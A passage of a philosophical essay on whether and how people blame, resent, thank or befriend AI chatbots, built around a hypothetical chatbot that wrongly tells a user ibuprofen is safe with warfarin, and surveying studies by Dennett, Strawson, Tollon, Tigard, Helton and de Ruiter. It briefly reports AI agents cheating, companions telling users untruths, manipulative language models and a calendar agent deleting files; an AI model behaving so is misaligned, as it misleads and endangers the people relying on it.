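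The first juror moved the AI's whole share to the company. The second scaled up everybody's share in proportion, and the third raised the shares of the victim and the user while lowering the company's. Of the 97 verdicts that had given the AI some fault, 71 (73%) ended with a noticeably larger share for the victim or the user. Much of this increase came from proportional scaling, as with the second juror, but in 26 of 95 verdicts (27%) the victim or the user got more than scaling would explain.

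If jurors were using "the AI" only as a name for the company behind it, they should have given all of the AI's share of the blame to the company. Most didn't, which suggests that at least some of them blamed the AI as a separate party. The evidence is weaker than the 73% suggests, because a juror who scales up everyone's share may just be making the numbers add up to 100.

Nguyen and colleagues also looked for a link between seeing a mind in AI and blaming it. At the end of the study, jurors rated how far the AI systems they use every day can plan, control themselves, and feel pain and pleasure. The ratings for planning and self-control and those for feeling correlated only slightly with the fault jurors had given the AI (0.12 and 0.11), and either correlation could easily be due to chance. This counts against the idea that people blame AI because they generally tend to see minds in it. But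 the ratings weren't about the AI systems in the cases. A juror may regard her own chatbot as a mere tool and still think that the system in the story chose to delete the files. The study therefore doesn't show whether jurors who ascribed intentions to the system in the case were more likely to blame it.

### Chatbots

*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes a study by Clara Colombatto and Stephen Fleming in which a majority of a representative US sample attributed some degree of conscious experience to ChatGPT. More frequent users attributed more. *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute* (2025) reports that the way a company describes its product can also influence which mental capacities people attribute to it. Both findings are about ascribing mental states, which people can do without blaming the model.

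*The Siren Song of LLMs* (2025) comes closer to studying blame, since its participants said whom they held responsible for manipulative behaviour by language models. Many named the company, others the model itself, and some the user who had let himself be manipulated. But holding the model responsible may not mean blaming it as one would blame a person. One participant's reason was that "the model itself might have bias", which is a complaint about a defect.

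A better test of Dennett's claim would examine how the same people respond to the same system. Researchers could give participants an agent like Ana's calendar program for a few weeks and have them predict what it will do, to see whether they expect it to act rationally on its aims. The program would then cancel something important. If participants who had explained its behaviour by its wants and beliefs were angrier than those who had explained it by its settings, this would be good evidence that one stance pulls people toward the other. Any who still predicted its behaviour from its wants and beliefs but were merely annoyed would show that people can separate the two stances.

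### Blame and a robot's voice

People who ascribe more agency to a machine may not always blame it more, as Dennett expected they would. *Who is responsible?* (Stedtler and Leventi, 2025), a paper on robot errors and blame, cites two experiments with conflicting results. In one, participants blamed a robot almost as much as a human when the researchers described it as autonomous, but only about as much as the surroundings when they described it as non-autonomous. In the other, participants held a partner more responsible if they perceived it as having less agency, whether the partner was a person, a computer or a robot.

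Stedtler and Leventi's own argument is philosophical rather than experimental. They think Strawson's followers often overlook how much resentment and similar attitudes enforce social expectations, including unjust ones. They also think people apply these expectations to machines. In one study they cite, men preferred apologetic voice assistants with female voices to apologetic ones with male voices. In another, men liked male robots that refused morally questionable commands, but not female robots that did the same.

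These studies measured liking rather than resentment. But resenting only the female robots would make no sense, since a robot that refuses a command shows no more ill will in a woman's voice than in a man's. Stedtler and Leventi worry mainly about the later effects on people, because there is some evidence that how people treat robots affects how they later treat one another. If so, a man who gets used to berating a female-voiced assistant for its mistakes may become quicker to blame women for theirs.

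## What attitude suits an agent that is not a fit target of resentment?

Ana's father takes warfarin, a drug that slows blood clotting, and he has hurt his back. She asks a chatbot whether he can take ibuprofen for a few days, and it assures her that he can. The combination raises the risk of serious bleeding, and he ends up in hospital with a bleeding stomach. Suppose that people predict this chatbot best by ascribing beliefs and desires to it, but that resenting it is unfitting because it isn't conscious and can't feel guilt. Ana still has to deal with it the next morning, when it asks about her father's back.

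Philosophers have suggested several attitudes a person could take toward a chatbot that is not a fit target of resentment. She could manage it as a hazard, play along with it as with a character in a play, treat it as something on its way to becoming a participant, criticise it without resenting it, or resent the people behind it instead. "The Problem with Counterfeit People", an essay Dennett published in 2023, suggests that she might also refuse to engage with it.

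### Managing the chatbot

The most obvious choice is to combine the intentional stance with the objective attitude, as the police negotiator did with the hostage-taker. Fabio Tollon defends the objective attitude toward AI in *Responsibility gaps and the reactive attitudes*, arguing that AI systems lack all three of Shoemaker's kinds of responsibility. An AI system doesn't care about anything, so what it does reveals nothing about its character. It can explain its output technically but can't justify it. And it can't weigh people's interests, so it can't show them too little regard.

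If Ana takes this attitude, she treats the advice as evidence about the chatbot. She might suppose that it wants to reassure people, and so expect it to play down other risks too. She would ask a pharmacist about drugs from now on, report the mistake to the company, and warn her brother, who uses the same chatbot. If it apologised, she would ignore the apology unless it helped her predict what the chatbot would say next time.

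Tollon wrote before the release of ChatGPT, and his third reason is less convincing now. A current model can list the people a decision affects and change its recommendation because of them. But his conclusion can still hold without that reason if, as we are supposing, resentment is unfitting on other grounds.

A bigger difficulty is that some people can't maintain the attitude. For *Reactive Attitudes in Human-AI Encounters*, De Ruiter (2026) interviewed eleven people who considered an AI companion on ChatGPT or Replika an important part of their lives. Chloe, who had grown close to hers while discussing literature, said she knew it was an algorithm. But when it said something hurtful, she asked it whether it really saw her that way, though she could have pressed a button to get a different reply. John, who works in IT, had expected the off switch to give him control, but found that it didn't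 once his emotions were involved.

De Ruiter recruited people because they were attached to a chatbot, so the interviews provide little evidence about people who use one to look up information about drugs. An attitude can also be right for its object even if it is hard to sustain, as calm is toward a harmless spider. Still, advice to view a chatbot objectively may be useless to the people who most need it.

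Georgia, another interviewee, did return to something like the objective attitude when her companion told her things that weren't true. She got angry at first, then reminded herself that its main goal was to strengthen the relationship with her, and that she should give it leeway she wouldn't give a human. If she forgot this, she said, "then that's my problem in some ways". She predicted the companion's behavior from its goal and exempted it from blame, as a defender of detached prediction would recommend. But she also took the blame herself. Ana shouldn't conclude so quickly that her father's bleeding is her own fault for asking, because a detached view of the chatbot doesn't settle whether the company was careless.

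### Playing along with a character

People often know that a robot is a machine and greet it anyway. Clark and Fischer (2023), in *Social robots as depictions of social agents*, argue that people do this because they take the robot to depict a character. They compare social robots to puppets, stage actors and ventriloquist dummies, according to Stanford News' *New model seeks to explain how humans interact socially with robots*. On this view, a hotel guest welcomed by a robot goes along with the pretence that a receptionist is welcoming him. Similarly, a child at a puppet show can shout at the crocodile without believing it is real.

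Clark and Fischer describe how people respond to the character a machine depicts, but one could also recommend responding that way. Ana could then be furious with the character, the way an audience hisses a villain, because the character can be callous even if the machine can't.

Veit and Browning (2023) argue in a short reply, *Social robots and the intentional stance*, that Dennett's stances help explain why people treat robots both as artefacts and as agents. From the design stance, the robot is something an engineer built to greet guests, while from the intentional stance it wants to know the guest's name. They use the stances to understand robots as interactive depictions, so they add to Clark and Fischer's account more than they reject it.

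Adding the stances to the pretence account is useful because people sometimes deal with robots without pretence. Dennett's chess player can expect the computer to protect its rook without imagining an opponent across the table. But the stances can't replace pretence entirely, since taking the intentional stance doesn't by itself explain why anyone would feel welcomed or insulted by a robot.

Other researchers objected that when people deal with robots, they treat them as real social agents, not as depictions. De Ruiter's interviews give some support to both sides. Tim considers his AI companion his romantic partner. When it first said it was in love with him, he asked how it knew, then wondered whether he was supposed to say it wasn't true. He told it that it was sweet, which sounds like make-believe because it kept the story going without settling whether he believed it.

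Lisa, a student, regards ChatGPT as a friend. She felt guilty about ordering it to summarise articles. Her account limited how many messages she could send, so she didn't thank it in a separate one, and she felt guilty about that too. She had to remind herself that she was only imagining it would feel bad, and even then she told de Ruiter that it "really won't feel that bad", as though it might feel slightly bad. People cry at films they know are fiction, but they don't normally have to talk themselves out of believing that the actor has died. De Ruiter concludes that some users experience their companions as "quasi-others", the philosopher Don Ihde's term for technology that seems to act with a character of its own and falls somewhere between a thing and a person.

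Pretence has a more practical problem in Ana's case. When an actor playing a doctor recommends ibuprofen, the audience knows not to take it as medical advice. Ana took the chatbot's answer as fact, and her father swallowed the pills. Scolding the character afterwards may make her feel better, but she has to drop the pretence to decide whom to ask about her father's medicines. Pretence suits a user playing a murder mystery with a chatbot much better than one who needs factual information.

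### Parents and psychoanalysts

Ana might instead mix the participant and objective attitudes, as Strawson thought parents do. In the lecture that Watson reprinted, he said that a young child is "potentially and increasingly capable" of holding moral attitudes and being their object, but isn't yet truly capable of either. He said that punishing a child is therefore both like and unlike punishing an adult.

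Strawson's other example is the psychoanalyst, who hopes to make it less necessary to suspend ordinary moral reactions to the patient. We speak of restoring the patient's freedom, and Strawson thought we mean that conscious purposes, and no longer only unconscious ones, come to explain what the patient does. For example, a man who is always late to meet his father might blame the traffic, then discover in analysis that he has been punishing his father. Once he knows this, he can decide whether to continue, and his father can fairly be hurt if he does.

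Both of Strawson's examples involve one individual who changes, partly because of how others treat him. Ana's chatbot doesn't develop this way as she uses it, because its weights normally stay the same. Language models can explain moral reasons far better than they could a few years ago, but this doesn't show that any one of them is becoming a participant, because the improvement is across a series of models. Each new model is a separate individual, though its developers have learned from their mistakes with earlier ones.

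*Find the Gap*, a paper on AI and responsible agency, points to a second difference. It accepts that reactive attitudes can influence future conduct as well as respond to past conduct. Even if I couldn't have prevented a harm, my victim's indignation can move me to make sure it doesn't happen again. Similarly, reproaching children treats them as slightly more responsible than they are, which can encourage them to become more responsible. But the paper argues that autonomous systems can't feel moral emotions and aren't receptive to those of people, so this kind of dialogue never begins.

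The claim about receptiveness is too strong for language models if it means that other people's emotions make no difference to what the models do. A chatbot that learns it has put a man in hospital will usually be more careful for the rest of the conversation, and Vaid's agents cheated less after a teammate's warning. But these systems may be responding only to information, whereas a reproach works on a six-year-old partly by making the child feel guilty. We are supposing that the chatbot can't feel guilt, so Ana's reproach would have to work without it.

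Developers are somewhat more like parents, because they do change the system by rewarding some of its behaviour and discouraging the rest. Some researchers also have an aim a little like the analyst's, since they want the reasons a model gives for its actions to be the ones that produced them. But parents know that babies normally become people they can resent and thank, whereas nobody knows whether language models ever will. If they never do, a developer who treats one as a future participant is preparing it for relationships it will never have.

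With the mixed attitude, Ana would explain to the chatbot why its advice was wrong, partly for the chatbot's moral education. At present, she would do more good by sending the explanation to the developer, who might use it in training. The comparison would be much better if a system kept learning from the people it dealt with, came to regard its past mistakes as its own, and began to hold its users to their promises.

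### Criticism without resentment

Perhaps Ana can keep some of her ordinary responses to a wrong and give up the others. In *Artificial Moral Responsibility*, Tigard (2021) argues that people can hold AI systems responsible in a workable sense, although he admits that this falls short of the robust responsibility we ascribe to one another. Sanctions are one way to do so, but he notes that they are less likely to work on a system that has surpassed humans in general intelligence.

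His proposal depends partly on what responsibility is. In a follow-up article, Tigard contrasts the view that responsibility is a fact about a person that others can discover with the view that it has more to do with how people react to and interact with that person. The second view leaves more room for holding a machine responsible, because people can start doing so without first proving that the machine has the right inner properties. But the machine must still be able to respond to being held responsible, which a river blamed for a flood cannot do.

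Tollon also discusses Tigard's idea of "technological answerability", the capacity of some machines to recognise that people are demanding an answer and to respond accordingly. Suppose Netflix recommends a series and a viewer asks why. The answer might mention what she has watched before, a sponsorship deal, or the likelihood that she will watch every episode in one sitting. It has to help her understand what produced the recommendation, but it doesn't have to describe the algorithm in detail or justify the recommendation morally. Tollon warns that companies may design answers that satisfy people but gloss over ethical problems in the system.

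After the bad advice, Ana would ask the chatbot why it had said ibuprofen was safe. It might reply that it had given the usual advice for healthy adults and overlooked the warfarin. She shouldn't simply believe this, because chatbots also give explanations that merely sound human, as Gemini did when it said it had a subconscious bias. But she can test the explanation. If the chatbot overlooked the warfarin, it should give the right answer when she mentions the drug prominently, and it may make the same mistake with other drugs she mentions only in passing.

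She can also tell it that it was wrong, ask what evidence it relied on, and trust it less. But she would have to give up forgiving it as well as resenting it. Sabrina, who has a romantic relationship with ChatGPT, told de Ruiter that she is more forgiving when it forgets something than when her husband does. She knows which conversations it can remember, whereas she takes her husband's forgetting as a sign that he wasn't paying attention. De Ruiter points out that Sabrina is excusing the program rather than forgiving it, because she thinks it did nothing culpable.

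A person can correct someone without resenting them, as an editor can when she returns a heavily marked manuscript. Strawson held that resentment, indignation and guilt persist or disappear together, but he didn't say that correction must persist or disappear with them.

The separation is so easy that this option may not be a real alternative to managing the chatbot. A detective can demand reasons from a suspect while viewing him objectively, and Ana asks her questions for the same purpose, to find out what she can rely on. But Tigard's proposal does add a reason to ask them. Someone who sees a chatbot purely as a hazard may stop using it after one mistake and never discover that it gives poor advice only when she leaves a drug's name until the end.

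### Is anger at the machine irrational?

In "Rage Against the Machine" (*Blog of the APA*, 2023), Elizabeth Cargile Williams thinks that people can reasonably keep attitudes beyond criticism toward machines. Williams gets angry at supermarket checkouts that fail to register an item's weight and then lock until an attendant checks that nobody is stealing. Williams also finds ChatGPT's ability to sound true disturbing in much the way a con artist is, and says that LinkedIn's endless notifications feel manipulative.

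Williams sets aside anger at machines that merely break, and asks whom these feelings are about. The checkout fairly directly reflects a company's wish to prevent theft, even if this annoys honest customers, so anger at it may really be anger at the company. ChatGPT's creators don't directly determine what it writes, so a response to its output seems to be at least partly a response to ChatGPT itself. Williams isn't convinced that such emotions are irrational, because they respond to patterns of values that the machine expresses, as our responses to art and video games may. Williams therefore suggests a third stance between Strawson's two, in which people can appraise a machine and be somewhat personally involved with it without treating it as responsible.

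Whether anger at a chatbot is fitting depends on what the angry person takes the chatbot to be. A critic can be disgusted by a film's cynicism without supposing that the film has wronged her. If Ana is angry that the chatbot is glib about danger, and it is, her anger reflects something true about it. But if she thinks "How could you do this to him?", she is treating it as someone who ought to have cared.

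Agential anger, as Tollon calls it, seeks revenge or retribution, and he points out that taking revenge on a phone would be absurd. Williams says that machines can communicate good will, ill will or indifference even if they have none of these attitudes. A mask can likewise have a contemptuous expression, and it may be reasonable to dislike the mask. It wouldn't be reasonable to resent it, because resentment is about the contempt behind an expression, and a mask has none.

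### Thanks and affection

We can also ask whether a chatbot is a fit target of friendlier attitudes than resentment. Ana may be touched when the chatbot asks how her father's back is, if she has forgotten for the moment that its advice put him in hospital. She may also be grateful for its help when she was looking for a job.

Helton (2026), in *ChatGPT Is Not Your Friend*, argues that two individuals can be friends only if each cares about the other, and is disposed to look after the other, for the other's sake. She thinks a human and a language model fail this test on both sides. The model can in a sense provide care by comforting Ana, but it doesn't care about her because it lacks consciousness and deep values. And Ana can't look after the model for its own sake, because it has no sake of its own. Similarly, she can in a way do her car good by servicing it, but what counts as good for the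 car depends on its function and what its owner wants.

Helton's argument is about friendship, but it is also relevant to gratitude, which is a response to someone's good will. If the chatbot doesn't care about Ana for her own sake, she can be very glad of its help, as a farmer is glad of rain, but there is no good will for her to be grateful for. Even people who love their AI companions seldom told de Ruiter that they felt grateful. Adele, recalling a time when her companion had pushed for something she didn't like, said, "You're here to make me happy".

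A reader of Helton's post objected that her whole argument depends on the presumption that language models have no interests of their own. The reader suggested that having desires that can be satisfied or frustrated might be enough to give them interests. A second reader answered that we can in principle explain what the models do without mentioning desires. Helton agreed, and compared a language model to the human visual system, which learns and makes predictions in a complex way, although we don't ascribe desires to it.

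The comparison with eyesight doesn't work for a system that people predict best as an agent. Ana can predict what she will see without asking what her eyesight wants, but to predict the chatbot she needs to ask what it is trying to do. Helton's stronger reply is that desires require feelings and experience, so successful prediction could never show that a model has desires. Dennett would reject this for the same reasons that he identified being a believer with being predictable as one.

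Affection requires less than friendship or gratitude does. Ana can take an objective attitude toward her chatbot and still be fond of it, as people are fond of old cars. She makes a mistake only if she treats her fondness as a reason to trust what the chatbot says about drugs.

### Resenting the people behind it

If a chatbot is the wrong target for resentment, the company behind it might be the right one. But in a 2016 article, the philosopher John Danaher predicted that people harmed by robots would often find nobody to blame. *Debunking (the) Retribution (Gap)* (Kraaijeveld, 2019) sets out Danaher's argument. When people see harm, they want to find and punish a culpable wrongdoer. As robots become more common and more autonomous, they will cause more harm, and people will look for someone to punish for it. Often, though, neither the robots nor their makers will deserve punishment, which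 leaves a "retribution gap," a desire to punish with no deserving target.

Danaher mainly feared that people would scapegoat the innocent and that they would stop supporting the law if it disappointed them. Kraaijeveld mentions a possible example. After a self-driving car killed Elaine Herzberg in Arizona in 2018, people near Phoenix threw rocks at self-driving vans that had not been involved and slashed their tyres, apparently in retaliation.

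Kraaijeveld thinks people shouldn't act on such impulses, and he relies on an argument by the philosopher Isaac Wiegman about their origins. Anger makes punishment seem worthwhile in itself, but anger evolved because punishing people had useful effects, such as deterring them from doing it again. It would have evolved for that reason whether or not punishment has any value apart from its effects. So feeling that punishment is deserved is no evidence that it is worthwhile in itself. Kraaijeveld compares the desire for retribution to an implicit bias, which people may not have chosen but can take steps to control.

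Kraaijeveld accepts that the argument extends beyond robots. If it works, it also discredits the feeling that a murderer deserves to suffer. It does less to discredit resentment. Punishing people at random wouldn't deter anyone, so anger would have been useful only if it was usually directed at those who had done the harm and might choose to do it again. Anger could therefore be a fairly good guide to who has shown ill will, even if it is a bad guide to whether that person should suffer.

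This lets Ana decide whether to resent the company based on what its managers knew and did, rather than on her need for someone to resent. If they knew that the chatbot often missed dangerous drug combinations and advertised it as a health adviser anyway, they showed disregard for people like her father, and resentment is fitting. If they had tested it carefully and told users to check with a pharmacist, there may have been no disregard to resent.

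Even when the facts are clear, it may not be obvious whom to resent. In *Reactive Attitudes and AI-Agents*, Andrew Rebera considers a pedestrian hit by a driverless car. As de Ruiter summarises his argument, the victim may feel that resenting the car is out of place. Resenting the designers is more natural, but it doesn't quite match the injury, because they only allowed the accident to happen and did nothing to this victim directly. Ana might feel similarly about an engineer who has never heard of her father. It may help her to remember that she can resent someone for carelessness toward everybody, as people resent a landlord who ignores the fire regulations.

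There is also a risk that people will blame the nearest human. *Responsibility Gaps and Retributive Dispositions* reports an experiment in which people in the United States, Japan and Germany were willing to hold human agents responsible for harm that AI systems caused on their watch. In Ana's family, the blame could fall on Ana, who passed on the advice. Her father may reasonably wish that she had rung the pharmacist. But if the chatbot had been right the previous fifty times, and the company had encouraged her to rely on it, she made an understandable mistake and didn't show him disregard.

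Oimann and Tollon, in *Responsibility Gaps and Technology*, argue that the debate about such gaps depends partly on how much the reactive attitudes matter to responsibility. Someone who cares mainly about compensation may see no gap here. Tigard cites Helen Nissenbaum's proposal to hold producers of computer systems strictly liable, so that they pay for the harm their products do even if nobody was careless. Ana's father could then have his hospital bill paid without proof of ill will. He might still want somebody to be sorry, which the law can't guarantee.

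### Counterfeit people

In his 2023 Atlantic essay "The Problem With Counterfeit People", Dennett warned that AI systems able to pass for human were a danger to society. He thought almost nobody could resist taking the intentional stance toward anything that talks sensibly, a tendency these systems exploit. He wanted governments to outlaw making such systems or passing them on, much as they outlaw counterfeit money.

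In 1973 Dennett described the choice of stance as a free one, which a chess player makes in order to win. He later warned about systems that in effect make the choice for us. The warning is consistent with his theory, since a stance can be both useful and hard to resist. But someone who takes the intentional stance toward a system because it predicts the system's behavior well may also be doing what a company designed the system to make her do.

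Counterfeit money harms even people who never handle it, because shopkeepers start to distrust real notes. Similarly, if programs can imitate Ana's voice on the telephone, her father has to be suspicious when she really rings. The analogy works best for a program that hides what it is. Ana knows her chatbot is a program, so it is more like toy money than a forgery. But people like Chloe also knew they were dealing with a program, and they still responded as they would to a person.

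Dennett proposed a legal remedy, addressed mainly to governments and companies. An individual user might conclude that she should not chat with anything built to seem like a friend. Miyahara and Shimizu, in *Discerning genuine and artificial sociality*, come close to recommending this. They discuss Blake Lemoine, a Google engineer who concluded in 2022 that the company's language model LaMDA was sentient. Its replies to him described feelings, and he reported that it wanted Google to get its consent before experimenting on it and to consider its well-being.

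Some philosophers hold that a good person would treat social robots considerately even if the robots feel nothing. They may argue that kicking a robot makes people crueller, or that only a cruel person would enjoy it. One might infer that a compassionate person would take LaMDA's requests seriously. Miyahara and Shimizu reply with Aristotle's view that a virtue lies between too much of a quality and too little. Someone who responds with compassion to every well-formed request, whatever its source, has too much compassion. She lacks practical wisdom, which here means stepping back from her first impression that somebody is there and considering the wider situation.

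They assume that systems like LaMDA are most likely not sentient, an assumption many people would now want them to defend. Since we are supposing that Ana's chatbot isn't conscious, their advice applies to her. She can leave its question about her father unanswered without being rude, and doing so would avoid the one-sided respect that van der Rijt and colleagues consider beneath a user's dignity.

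But Ana can refuse to engage with the chatbot socially while still taking the intentional stance toward it, and she would be less safe without that stance. The target of a swindle needs to ask what the swindler wants her to believe and why. If Ana suspects that the chatbot asks after her father to keep her talking, she is ascribing a desire to it, and doing so puts her on her guard. She can do this without resenting the chatbot or feeling that she owes it a reply.
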